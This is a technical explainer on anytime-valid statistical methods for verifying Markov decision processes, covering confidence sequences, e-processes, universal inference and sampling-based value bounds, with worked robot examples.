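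Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to earn rewards by trial and error, already had a solution. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents an algorithm called UCRL2, which keeps a set of Markov decision processes that are plausible given the data and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for the most favourable of them. It computes a new policy when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, so both the timing of these updates and the visit counts depend on the data.

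Suppose the algorithm has reached step 1,000 and has tried a certain action in a certain state 40 times. The number 40 is random, but it must lie between 1 and 999. If the confidence regions for all 999 possible counts are correct, then so is the one that the algorithm uses. Jaksch and colleagues apply this idea at every step t, in an MDP with S states and A actions per state:

1. For one state-action pair and one fixed count n, they choose the region for the transition probabilities so that it is wrong with probability at most δ/(20t⁷SA).
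2. Adding this up over all counts from 1 to t − 1 gives less than δ/(20t⁶SA).
3. Adding this up over all SA pairs gives less than δ/(20t⁶). The same argument for the average rewards gives less than δ/(60t⁶), so the total is less than δ/(15t⁶).

Adding the last figure over all steps gives less than 0.07δ, so the true MDP is in the plausible set at every step with probability above 1 − 0.07δ. The seventh power of t has only a limited effect on the radius of a region for n visits, √(14S log(2At/δ)/n), where it appears as a factor of 7 in the 14. The region for a pair that the algorithm no longer visits slowly grows, because t increases while n does not.

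A verifier can avoid this growth by giving each action its own grid, based on that action's trial count instead of the total number of steps. With m intervals in the model, the interval after n trials of an action can be assigned 6δ/(π²n²m) of the error budget δ. These shares add up to δ over all counts and all intervals, so the guarantee holds even when the trial counts are random and the checks are repeated.

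The tool can also recompute an action's interval only when that action's count reaches 100, 200, 400 and so on. These counts are fixed in advance, although the data determine when the action reaches each one. This allows the better rate of the doubling grid, but each action's interval is not updated between those counts.

### When is dividing δ the right choice?

Dividing δ works well when the checks are few and the analyst knows their number in advance. For example, a team might plan to verify a robot's model after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 trials of each action. With δ = 0.05, each check gets a share of 0.0125, which the tool divides among the transitions as usual. The team can keep its existing software and any sound fixed-time interval, including the narrower Clopper–Pearson interval.

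The method becomes wasteful when there are many checks close together. The intervals after 10,000 and 10,001 trials are almost identical, so if one is wrong, the other usually is too. But the union bound adds their error probabilities as if they were never wrong at the same time.

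## How do confidence sequences stay valid at every sample size?

A confidence sequence gives one interval for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the intervals contain the true value. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins.

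Hoeffding intervals form a confidence sequence if the interval at trial n is allowed an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), but they are wider than necessary because the union bound ignores how similar neighbouring intervals are. Tighter constructions treat the whole run as one process and bound the probability that it ever deviates too far.

### From all sample sizes to every stopping time

A confidence sequence for a transition's true probability is valid at all times simultaneously if and only if it is valid at every stopping time. Kueffner and colleagues give a short proof.

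1. Suppose the all-times statement holds. If the interval is wrong when the analyst stops, then at least one interval in the sequence is wrong, which has probability at most δ.
2. Suppose instead that the interval is wrong with probability at most δ at every stopping time. Consider the rule "stop at the first interval that misses p, or at trial N if none has missed it by then". This is a stopping time, and it ends with a wrong interval whenever any of the first N intervals is wrong, so that event has probability at most δ. Since this is true for every N, the chance that any interval in the endless sequence is wrong is also at most δ.

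Howard and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds at times that are not stopping times. An analyst can look back over a finished run, pick the trial at which the estimate was highest and report the interval from that trial. The probability that this interval misses the true value is still at most δ.

### A bet that cannot be expected to grow

Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th trial of an action leads to s′, and 0 otherwise. After n trials with k successes, the difference between the number of successes and its expected value is Sₙ = k − np. For a fixed number λ > 0, define

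Mₙ = exp(λSₙ − λ²Vₙ/2), with Vₙ = n/4.

The quantity Vₙ is the largest variance that Sₙ can have, because the variance of a single 0/1 outcome is at most 1/4. The process starts at M₀ = 1, and trial n multiplies it by exp(λ(Xₙ − p) − λ²/8). Hoeffding proved that exp(λ(Xₙ − p)) has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8), so the multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened in earlier trials. Statisticians call outcomes that satisfy such a bound sub-Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable with variance 1/4 meets the bound with equality.

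For example, with p = 0.4 and λ = 0.17, a success raises M by about 10 per cent and a failure lowers it by about 7 per cent. Since failures are more common, these changes almost exactly cancel out on average.

A test supermartingale is a non-negative process M that starts at 1 and whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. (If the two are always equal, M is a test martingale.) Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret M as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and reinvests everything in bets that are at best fair. Such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ.

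To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ or at trial N, whichever comes first. Stopping early cannot make the bets favourable, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability q, those runs alone contribute at least q/δ to the expected wealth, so q/δ ≤ 1 and q ≤ δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds for an endless run. The bound is slightly loose because M usually jumps past 1/δ, but Ramdas and colleagues regard this as a minor effect in practice.

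Taking logarithms turns the condition Mₙ < 1/δ into

Sₙ < log(1/δ)/λ + λn/8.

The right-hand side is a straight line in n, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Sₙ stays below it for ever. To bound Sₙ on both sides, we use a second process with −λ in place of λ and give each process half of δ. Dividing by n then gives a confidence sequence around k/n with half-width

log(2/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

The analyst has to choose λ before seeing the data. Setting λ = √(8 log(2/δ)/m) minimizes the half-width at m trials, giving √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). This is exactly the Hoeffding half-width, so extending the guarantee to all other sample sizes doesn't widen the interval at the planned size m. The widths match because Hoeffding's proof bounds the chance that Mₘ reaches 1/δ at the single time m, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound for the whole run.

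At any sample size n other than the planned size m, the line's interval is wider than a Hoeffding interval for n trials by the factor (√(n/m) + √(m/n))/2. This factor is 1.25 at four times the planned sample size and about 5 at a hundred times. The half-width also never falls below λ/8. With δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the half-width is 0.043 at 1,000 trials and stays above 0.021 however long the run continues, so a verifier that needs more precision than this cannot rely on a single line.

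### Joining lines over longer and longer periods

Stitching uses many lines, each over the range of sample sizes where it is tight. Howard and colleagues construct the boundary in four steps:

1. They divide the sample sizes into epochs that grow by a constant factor η. With η = 2, the epochs are 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on.
2. They give each epoch a share of the error budget. The shares fall as 1/1ˢ, 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ, …, for some s > 1, so that they have a finite sum.
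3. Within each epoch, they use the line that is tightest at the geometric mean of the two ends. With η = 2, the line is then only about 1.5 per cent wider at the ends than a Hoeffding interval with the same share.
4. They apply the union bound to the epochs and draw a smooth curve above all the pieces.

For a sum with variance bound v, the resulting one-sided boundary with error probability α is

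k₁ √(v (s log log(ηv/v₀) + log(ζ(s)/(α(log η)ˢ)))), with k₁ = (η^(1/4) + η^(−1/4))/√2.

Here v₀ is the value of v at which the first epoch starts, and ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. A larger η means fewer epochs to cover but makes the lines looser at the ends of each epoch. A larger s shifts the budget toward earlier epochs.

Howard and colleagues suggest η = 2 and s = 1.4. For the 0/1 outcomes of a transition, these values give a confidence sequence around k/n with half-width

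0.85 √((log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ))/n).

(Kueffner and colleagues print a version of this formula without the factor of 1/4 for the variance of a 0/1 outcome. It is valid but about twice as wide.)

The half-width shrinks at the rate √(log log n/n), the fastest that the law of the iterated logarithm allows. An ordinary union bound over a grid of doubling sample sizes achieves the same rate but leaves long gaps between checks. Stitching avoids these gaps by applying a union bound over the epochs and using Ville's inequality to cover every sample size within each epoch.

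### Averaging over many lines

The second way to stay tight over many sample sizes is the method of mixtures. Ville and Abraham Wald used it early on, and Robbins and his co-authors developed it around 1970. The gambler divides the initial unit of money among many values of λ before the first trial. The total wealth is then an average of test supermartingales, so it is also a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies. If Sₙ becomes unusually large at any sample size, some of the money was on a suitable λ and has grown.

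With weights from a normal distribution centred on 0, the average has a closed form:

√(r/(n + r)) × exp(2Sₙ²/(n + r)).

The constant r > 0 sets how widely the bets are spread: a smaller r puts more money on large values of λ. Since the weights include negative values of λ, the average grows whether Sₙ is far above 0 or far below it, and there is no need to split δ between the two sides. The average stays below 1/δ as long as k/n is within

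√((n + r) log((n + r)/(δ²r)))/(2n)

of p. For δ = 0.05, the interval is tightest, relative to 1/√n, at about 8.2r trials. An analyst who expects to need about 1,000 trials should therefore choose r ≈ 122. The table compares the half-widths of the three constructions for δ = 0.05, with the line and the mixture both tuned for 1,000 trials.

| Trials | Single line | Stitched | Normal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
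| 100 | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0236 | 0.0211 | 0.0162 |
| 100,000 | 0.0217 | 0.0068 | 0.0056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0215 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |

The line gives the narrowest interval near its planned sample size, but the mixture interval is only about 12 per cent wider there and is much narrower later. The stitched interval eventually becomes narrower than the mixture interval, which shrinks at the slower rate √(log n/n). With these settings, the stitched interval is the narrower of the two only below about 90 trials and above about 100 million.

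Howard and colleagues also compared a normal mixture with a numerically computed boundary that has a better long-run rate. The mixture was tighter over about three orders of magnitude of sample size. They point out that an experiment rarely runs for more than a hundred times its shortest possible length, and they recommend mixtures over stitching in practice.

The choice of r is not critical, as long as the analyst guesses the sample size low rather than high. In units of √(n/4), the largest standard deviation Sₙ can have, the mixture's boundary is about 3.0 at the planned sample size and only 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

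For sub-Gaussian outcomes in general, a boundary that is lower than the mixture's at some sample sizes must be higher at others or have a higher error probability. But the outcomes of a transition can only be 0 or 1, so the mixture's boundary can be improved when p is far from 1/2.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

All three constructions allow for a variance of 1/4, which is correct only for p = 1/2. With p = 0.01, the variance is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is about 0.1 instead of 0.5. The intervals are then about five times wider than necessary, and reaching a given width takes about 25 times as many trials. This matters for verification because failure probabilities are often small.

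Putting a variance estimated from the data into the mixture formula can make the intervals too narrow. Howard and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 trials each, with p = 0.01, and the intervals missed the true value more often than δ allows. The shortcut is especially risky for rare events, because runs with too few successes give estimates that are too low for both the probability and the variance.

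An empirical Bernstein sequence uses the observed variance safely. Before each trial, the analyst predicts the outcome, for example as the average of the previous outcomes. Let Wₙ be the sum of the squared prediction errors so far. For 0 ≤ λ < 1, Howard and colleagues show that

exp(λSₙ − (−log(1 − λ) − λ)Wₙ)

is a test supermartingale. Unlike the shortcut, this process takes into account that Wₙ is itself random. The guarantee holds for any predictions made before the outcomes, although better predictions give narrower intervals. Stitching then gives, for δ = 0.05, the half-width

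(1.7 √(W(log log(2W) + 3.8)) + 3.4 log log(2W) + 13)/n,

where W is the larger of Wₙ and 1. At 10,000 trials and p = 0.01, W is about 99 and the half-width is about 0.0058, compared with 0.0211 for the ordinary stitched interval. With p = 0.5, it is about 0.0228, which is slightly wider than the ordinary interval.

The action in the earlier example leads to permanent success with probability 0.01 and permanent failure with probability 0.01. Estimating each probability to within 0.005 takes about 185,000 trials with the ordinary stitched interval at δ = 0.05, but about 12,700 with the empirical Bernstein interval.

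For 0/1 outcomes, the success probability p determines the variance, p(1 − p), so a method can avoid estimating the variance separately. Howard and colleagues do this with a beta-binomial mixture, which averages over possible success probabilities and is closely related to likelihood-ratio tests. In their simulations with p = 0.01, the mixture gave slightly narrower intervals than the empirical Bernstein sequence.

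### Betting against each candidate value

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas published a more direct use of betting in 2024. In its basic form, a gambler bets against each candidate value q for the unknown probability. Before trial i, the gambler chooses a stake λᵢ, and the outcome multiplies the wealth by

1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − q).

The stake may depend on all earlier outcomes, but it must be small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If q is the true probability, the multiplier has an expected value of 1, so the wealth is a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The confidence set after n trials contains every q against which the gambler's wealth is still below 1/δ.

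Suppose a robot's action has not failed in any trial. To test a failure probability of q = 0.1, the gambler bets half the money that failures are rarer than this, with a stake of −1, and the other half that they are more common. Each trial without a failure multiplies the first half by 1.1, while a failure would multiply it by 0.1. After 39 trials without a failure, the first half has grown from 0.5 to about 20.6, which exceeds 1/δ = 20 for δ = 0.05, so the gambler can rule out q = 0.1. With a sample size fixed in advance, ruling it out takes 36 such trials using a Clopper–Pearson interval and 185 using a Hoeffding interval.

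This stake suits a run without failures, and a single failure would have lost the first half 90 per cent of its money. A practical method adjusts the stakes to the outcomes so far, but then it has to track the wealth against many values of q. Kueffner and colleagues note that such confidence sequences typically have no closed form and that updating them takes time proportional to the length of the history.

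Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derived closed forms that are slightly wider but easier to compute. One of them, as Kueffner and colleagues present it, takes the straight-line construction and lets λ change from trial to trial. The interval is centred on an average of the outcomes with weights λᵢ, and its half-width is

(log(2/δ) + Σλᵢ²/8)/Σλᵢ.

This is the half-width of the single line when λᵢ is the same for every trial. The interval's width keeps shrinking towards zero if λᵢ falls roughly as 1/√(i log i). A Bernstein version replaces the variance bound of 1/4 with the squared prediction errors, and uses a larger λᵢ when the observed variance is small.

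### What the analyst may do, and what the proofs assume

An analyst with a confidence sequence can compute the interval after every trial and stop for any reason, even one nobody thought of beforehand. A team that stops after 2,000 trials, reports the interval and later needs more precision can add trials to the same sequence at the same δ.

As with a divided error budget, the analyst can also report the overlap of all the intervals so far. When the assumptions hold, the overlap is empty with probability at most δ, so Howard and colleagues suggest that an empty overlap most likely means the underlying probability has changed.

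The analyst must choose η, s or r before seeing the data, although the stakes in a betting sequence can depend on past outcomes. If the analyst computes three mixtures with different values of r and reports the narrowest, the guarantee fails unless each mixture uses δ/3. A model with many transitions still needs the union bound over its intervals.

The main assumption is that each new outcome has the same mean p, given everything that happened before. The outcomes need not be independent, because the proofs above bound only the expected effect of the next trial given the past. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the assumption holds for successive trials of any one action, even if earlier outcomes affect when the tool tries that action again. The interval after the 40th trial belongs to the sequence whenever that trial takes place, so the random number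 of trials is no longer a problem.

If the mean changes, the line, the stitched interval, the normal mixture and the empirical Bernstein interval each still cover the average of the conditional means over the trials so far. But this average can differ from the current probability, and since it moves from trial to trial, the overlap of past intervals is no longer guaranteed to contain its current value.

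## How do e-processes test a model or a property as data accumulate?

An e-process measures the evidence against a hypothesis as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth is at most 1 at every stopping time. By Ville's inequality, an analyst who rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/δ does so falsely with probability at most δ.

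Some hypotheses contain only one model, such as "this transition has probability 0.5". A test martingale for that model is an e-process. Other hypotheses contain many models, such as "the robot reaches its goal with probability at most 0.5". An e-process for such a hypothesis must have an expected value of at most 1 under every model it contains, and often no useful test martingale meets this requirement.

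### A test for one transition probability

Suppose an analyst wants to test whether an action succeeds with probability q. Before trial i, the analyst predicts the probability of success, uᵢ, from the earlier trials alone. A success then multiplies the wealth by uᵢ/q, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − uᵢ)/(1 − q). After n trials, the wealth is

Mₙ(q) = (likelihood of the outcomes under the predictions) / (likelihood of the outcomes under q).

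The top line is the product of the probabilities that the analyst gave to each outcome just before it occurred, called the predictive likelihood.

If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier at trial i is

q × uᵢ/q + (1 − q) × (1 − uᵢ)/(1 − q) = uᵢ + (1 − uᵢ) = 1.

This holds whatever happened in earlier trials, because the analyst chose uᵢ before trial i. The wealth is therefore a test martingale when q is true. These are the same bets as in the betting confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, but here the analyst chooses the prediction uᵢ, which determines the stake λᵢ = (uᵢ − q)/(q(1 − q)).

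Kueffner and colleagues make the predictions with a rule called the Beta test, which starts from a prior distribution over the success probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the prediction after k successes in n trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows a gambler who uses these predictions to bet against q = 0.5.

| Trial | Outcome | Predicted probability of this outcome | Wealth afterwards |
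|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | success | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 | failure | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | success | 3/5 | 0.80 |

Under a uniform prior, all n + 1 possible numbers of successes are equally likely before the first trial. The wealth therefore has a short formula:

Mₙ(q) = 1/((n + 1) × B), where B is the binomial probability of exactly k successes in n trials under q.

With 8 successes in 10 trials and q = 0.5, B is 45/1024, or about 0.044. The wealth is 1/(11 × 0.044), or about 2.07, which is below the threshold of 20 for δ = 0.05. With 20 successes in 25 trials, the wealth is about 24, which is enough to reject q = 0.5. With 80 successes in 100 trials, B is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the wealth is about 2.3 × 10⁷.

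Having to learn the success probability reduces the gambler's wealth. Someone who knew that it was 0.8 and predicted 0.8 every time would have about 2.3 × 10⁸ after the same 100 trials, ten times as much as the gambler. Ramdas and colleagues explain that predicting with the true probability maximizes the expected logarithm of the wealth. The ratio between the two wealths grows only in proportion to √n, whereas the gambler's wealth grows exponentially when q is false.

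### Good and bad predictions

The proof holds for any predictions made before the outcomes, so an analyst could take them from an engineer's guess or a simulator. Poor predictions slow the test but do not raise its error probability. In the earlier example of a robot's action that never fails, the gambler ruled out a failure probability of 0.1 after 39 trials. The Beta test with a uniform prior needs 69 trials because the prior initially gives every failure probability equal weight.

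A prediction of exactly 0 or 1 can leave the test permanently unable to reject. Kueffner and colleagues also define a version that predicts with the plain average of the earlier outcomes. If the first few trials are all successes, this average is 1, so the first failure has a predicted probability of 0 and the wealth falls to 0. Every later step multiplies the wealth, so it stays at 0 and the test can no longer reject, either falsely or correctly. This happens in every run in which both outcomes occur.

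Ramdas and colleagues warn against such predictions for discrete data and recommend smoothing the average slightly, as the uniform prior does. In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, the plain-average version performed about as well as the Beta test, so their code presumably avoids the problem.

An analyst who cannot decide between two prediction rules can use the method of mixtures by splitting the initial money between them before the first trial.

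Evidence from successive experiments can be combined by multiplication. Suppose one team bets against a hypothesis and turns one unit of wealth into 5, and a second team then collects new data and turns one unit into 6. Their combined wealth is 30, which passes the threshold of 20. This is valid even if the second team started only because the first result looked promising, since its bets are still fair or unfavourable given everything that came before, if the hypothesis is true.

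The wealth can fall after a high point. One divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that remains valid at every stopping time, but the highest wealth itself is not an e-process because its expected value can exceed 1.

### From tests to an interval

As with other betting confidence sequences, the analyst keeps in the interval every candidate value q against which the wealth is still at most 1/δ. The analyst does not need to divide δ among the candidates, because the interval is wrong only if the test rejects the one candidate that is the true value.

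For the Beta test with a uniform prior, the interval contains every q that gives the observed count a binomial probability of at least δ/(n + 1). With 400 successes in 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.00005, and the interval runs from about 0.346 to 0.455. With 10 successes, it runs from about 0.002 to 0.028. The normal mixture tuned for 1,000 trials gives an interval with a half-width of 0.048 in both cases, which is narrower than the Beta interval for 400 successes but much wider for 10. The Beta test uses the exact distribution of 0/1 outcomes, so it accounts for the small variance of a rare event.

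The calculation also takes little computation. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the logarithm of Mₙ(q) is a convex function of q, with its minimum at k/n. The wealth therefore rises as q moves away from k/n in either direction, and the values of q that the test has not rejected form a single interval. A computer can find each end by bisection, which repeatedly halves the search range. With a fixed prior, the calculation needs only n and k, not the whole history.

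### Testing all the successors together

Most actions in an MDP can have more than two outcomes. An analyst could build a separate interval for each successor's probability, but would then have to divide δ among the intervals. A likelihood ratio can instead test the whole next-state distribution at once. Before each trial, the analyst predicts a probability for every successor. When the system moves to state r, the analyst multiplies the wealth against a candidate distribution Q by the predicted probability of r divided by Q(r). If Q is the true distribution, the expected multiplier is the sum of the predicted probabilities, which is 1.

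With m possible successors and a uniform prior over distributions, the predicted probability of successor r after n trials is (k_r + 1)/(n + m), where k_r is the number of moves to r so far. The confidence set consists of the distributions against which the wealth is at most 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true distribution at every sample size.

The set can have many dimensions and is awkward to describe, but robust value iteration does not need a description of it. For each action, the algorithm only needs the lowest and highest average of the successors' current values V(r) that the set allows. Kueffner and colleagues call their method for finding these averages the value test. In Theorem 6, they show that if every successor has occurred at least once and the values are not all equal, the distribution with the lowest average has the form

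Q(r) = k_r/(η + V(r)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1,

for some number η. (The exception is a set that contains only the observed frequencies.) A very large η gives almost exactly the observed frequencies. Lowering η moves probability towards the successors with low values, and the wealth against Q steadily rises. The computer lowers η until the wealth reaches exactly 1/δ. It thus searches for a single number, however many successors there are. To find the highest average, it repeats the search with −V in place of V.

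Suppose a robot's action can lead to a ditch with value 0, a slope with value 0.5 or the goal with value 1. In 100 trials, it lands in the ditch 20 times, on the slope 30 times and at the goal 50 times, so the observed average value is 0.65. With δ = 0.05 and a uniform prior, the search for the lowest average stops at η ≈ 0.652. The worst distribution gives the ditch probability 0.353, the slope 0.299 and the goal 0.348, for an average of about 0.498. The best distribution has an average of about 0.782.

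The analyst could instead give each successor its own Beta interval with error probability δ/3 and apply the usual calculation for an interval MDP. The average value would lie between about 0.483 and 0.793, a range about 9 per cent wider than the joint test gives. Part of the difference comes from dividing δ. The rest arises because separate intervals allow several estimates to be badly wrong at once, a combination that the joint test may have ruled out. The joint test's advantage can be greater when an action has many successors.

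The values V(r) change from round to round and depend on data from the rest of the model. This does not affect the guarantee, because the test never uses V to decide which distributions to reject. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the bounds are correct for every V. A method that bet directly on the average value would need to fix V before each trial, and its bounds would not automatically hold for every V.

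A known successor that has not occurred yet requires separate treatment. Its probability affects the likelihood only by reducing the probability left for the other successors. If it has the lowest value, the worst-case calculation must therefore give it the largest probability that the test does not reject.

### When one gambler is not enough

For a hypothesis with several models, the obvious approach is to look for a bet that is fair or unfavourable under all of them. Suppose a robot's gripper comes in two versions, which fail with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the hypothesis is that the robot has one of the two. A bet on the next trial pays a after a failure and b after a success. To be fair under both versions, it must satisfy

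0.3a + 0.7b = 1 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which means not betting. If the gambler may also make unfavourable bets, each "= 1" becomes "≤ 1". Averaging the two conditions then gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≤ 1. The gambler therefore still cannot expect to make money if the true failure probability is 0.5, so no single betting game can expose this error.

Ramdas and colleagues describe the solution as playing a separate game against each model and recording the lowest wealth. Suppose the gripper fails 50 times in 100 trials. Using the Beta test, the gambler's wealth is about 760 in the game against 0.3 and, by symmetry, in the game against 0.7. The lowest wealth is therefore about 760, so the analyst can reject the whole hypothesis.

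The lowest wealth is an e-process. If the gripper fails with probability 0.3, the wealth in the game against 0.3 is a test martingale. The lowest wealth never exceeds that wealth, so its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1. The same argument applies to 0.7. However, the lowest wealth need not be a supermartingale under either model, because the game with the lowest wealth can change from trial to trial.

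### Testing the property itself

The same idea allows an analyst to test a property without first computing an interval for each transition. The hypothesis is that the system violates the property, and it contains every model in which this is true. The lowest wealth over all these models is

Eₙ = (predictive likelihood of the data) / (highest likelihood of the data under any violating model).

If Eₙ reaches 1/δ, the analyst declares that the system satisfies the property. If the system violates the property, the probability of this error is at most δ. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) gives the argument. Its basic version uses one half of a fixed data set to choose a model and the other half to compare likelihoods. The sequential version replaces the split with predictions made before each observation.

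Suppose a robot has to complete two actions in a row, and the property is that it completes both with probability above 0.5. The first action succeeds in 80 of 100 trials and the second in 90 of 100, so the estimated probability of completing both is 0.72. The analyst tests the property with δ = 0.05 as follows:

1. The analyst computes the predictive likelihood for each action with a uniform prior and multiplies the two together.
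2. The violating models are all pairs of success probabilities x and y with xy ≤ 0.5. Of these, the pair that fits the data best is about x = 0.618 and y = 0.809.
3. The analyst divides the predictive likelihood by the likelihood under this pair. The result is about 377, well above the threshold of 20, so the analyst declares that the property holds.

With separate Beta intervals, the same data would not be enough to rule out a probability below 0.5. Each action gets half of δ, and the lower ends of the intervals are about 0.64 and 0.76, which multiply to about 0.49. The direct test rules out every value up to about 0.53. The separate intervals give a lower bound because they allow both actions to have their lowest probabilities at the same time, although that pair of values fits the data very badly.

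The guarantee holds even if the tool uses earlier results to choose the next action. The likelihoods cover only the next state given the chosen action, and each new multiplier still has an expected value of 1 under the true model.

A low Eₙ does not show that the system violates the property, because there may just be too little data. To look for a violation, the analyst can run a second e-process against the hypothesis that the property holds. Each test can use the whole of δ, because only one of the two hypotheses is true and so only one test can make a false rejection.

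The main difficulty is computing the denominator of Eₙ, which requires finding the best-fitting model that violates the property. In the example, a search along the curve xy = 0.5 is enough. In a large MDP, this may be a hard optimization problem because the reachability value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, especially if the system can revisit states.

Wasserman and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the highest likelihood is enough. Dividing by a number that is too large only makes Eₙ smaller, so the test stays valid but needs more data. A verifier could therefore search a larger but simpler set of models that includes all the violating ones. If a search gets stuck at a model with less than the highest likelihood, Eₙ is too large and the guarantee no longer holds.

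Two similar ratios do not have this guarantee in general. The classical likelihood ratio also uses the highest likelihood in the numerator, from a model fitted to the same data. Ramdas and colleagues note that this exaggerates the evidence against the hypothesis. A Bayes factor instead uses an average over the violating models in the denominator. Its expected value, averaged over the prior, is at most 1, but it can exceed 1 for a particular violating model.

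Universal inference can also be quite conservative. Wasserman and colleagues simulated a test of whether 200 observations come from one normal distribution or a mixture of two. The permitted probability of a false rejection was 0.1, but false rejections were extremely rare. A bootstrap test, which estimates the null distribution by resampling, detected mixtures more often, although nobody has proved that it controls the error probability in this problem. The simulation used the version of universal inference that splits the data, so it does not directly measure how conservative the sequential version is.

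*Universal Inference* is mainly about models for which standard tests are hard to justify. One suggested application is testing the number of states in a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states the analyst cannot see directly.

### A Bayesian version of the same guarantee

The uniform-prior test also has a simple Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the analyst has a list of candidate models and gives each model θ a prior probability π(θ). After n observations, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability

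πₙ(θ) = π(θ) × Lₙ(θ)/L̄ₙ,

where Lₙ(θ) is the likelihood of the data under θ and L̄ₙ is the average likelihood over all the models, weighted by the prior. Rearranging gives

π(θ)/πₙ(θ) = L̄ₙ/Lₙ(θ).

The right-hand side is a predictive likelihood divided by the likelihood under θ. If θ is the true model, this ratio is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true model always stays above δ times its prior probability.

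The models whose posterior is above this threshold therefore form an anytime-valid confidence set. For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, each with a prior probability of 0.001. With δ = 0.05, the analyst can discard any model whose posterior falls to 0.00005 or below. A cautious analyst could then compute the probability of harm under each remaining model and report the highest.

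For continuous parameters, the same argument applies to probability densities. A uniform prior on a success probability has density 1 everywhere, so the wealth against q in the Beta test is one divided by the posterior density at q. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the posterior density at 0.5 is about 0.48, so the wealth is about 2.07. Wasserman and colleagues mention this kind of set as an alternative to splitting the data, but note that the average over the prior can be hard to compute in complicated models.

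This guarantee holds for whichever model on the list is true, even one the analyst considered very unlikely, so the prior need not represent anyone's real beliefs. An ordinary 95 per cent credible set contains models with a total posterior probability of 95 per cent, and its coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01, a credible set may leave it out before the first observation. The set based on the ratio of posterior to prior starts with every model on the list, because every ratio is 1 before any data arrive.

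The argument still applies only if the true model is on the list, or within the family that the prior covers. Otherwise, it gives no guarantee about the truth, even if one model ends up with almost all the posterior probability. A true model with a low prior probability may be in the confidence set while its posterior probability is still tiny, so an average over the posterior can give it almost no weight.

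### Why martingales keep appearing

Most methods whose guarantees hold at every sample size use a non-negative martingale or supermartingale, though the methods look very different. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that every admissible confidence sequence, e-process or sequential test must use non-negative martingales, openly or implicitly. For p-values, a related process called a max-martingale can take their place. A method is admissible if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better, where "better" means a smaller set for confidence sequences and a larger value for e-processes.

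The straight-line confidence sequence falls short of this standard. Its multiplier is exp(λ(X − p) − λ²/8), where the last term allows for the largest possible variance. With λ = 0.17 and a true probability of 0.01, the gambler's expected wealth shrinks by about 0.35 per cent per trial. After 1,000 trials it is only about 0.03, although Ville's inequality would still hold if it were 1. Replacing λ²/8 with the exact correction for each candidate p turns the process into a martingale and gives an interval that is never wider than the original. The likelihood ratios in the Beta test and the value test are already exact martingales, so they need no such correction.

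The theorem also applies to methods that divide δ among many checks. Even if such a method is defined without a martingale, some martingale method gives intervals at least as narrow on every data set. The theorem does not show how large the improvement is or which martingale to choose. Many martingales can be admissible for the same problem, and each grows faster under some alternatives than under others, so an analyst still has to choose predictions that suit the system.

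## How does a verifier use these tools on a whole model?

Each confidence sequence covers only one state-action pair, so a verifier has to divide δ among all the pairs in the model. It must also turn the intervals into bounds on the reachability value while data are arriving.

### One confidence sequence for each pair

The algorithm of Kueffner and colleagues works as follows:

1. The tool divides δ equally among the state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05 and 100 pairs, each pair gets 0.0005.
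2. The tool starts one confidence sequence for each pair. The sequence advances only when the tool tries that pair.
3. Every state gets a lower and an upper bound on its value. Both are 1 at a target state. Both are 0 at a state with no path to a target. Elsewhere they start at 0 and 1.
4. The tool simulates a path from the initial state, always taking the action with the highest current upper bound.
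5. After each step, the tool adds the observed successor to the pair's data and updates the state's bounds with one step of robust value iteration.
6. Once the two bounds at the initial state differ by less than ε, the tool stops. Until then, it resets the system whenever a path ends and simulates another.

Trying an action with a high upper bound is useful because the action is either good or poorly understood. Brázdil and colleagues developed this kind of guided sampling. They found that it can give tight bounds on some models after visiting only a small fraction of the states, when the transition probabilities are known.

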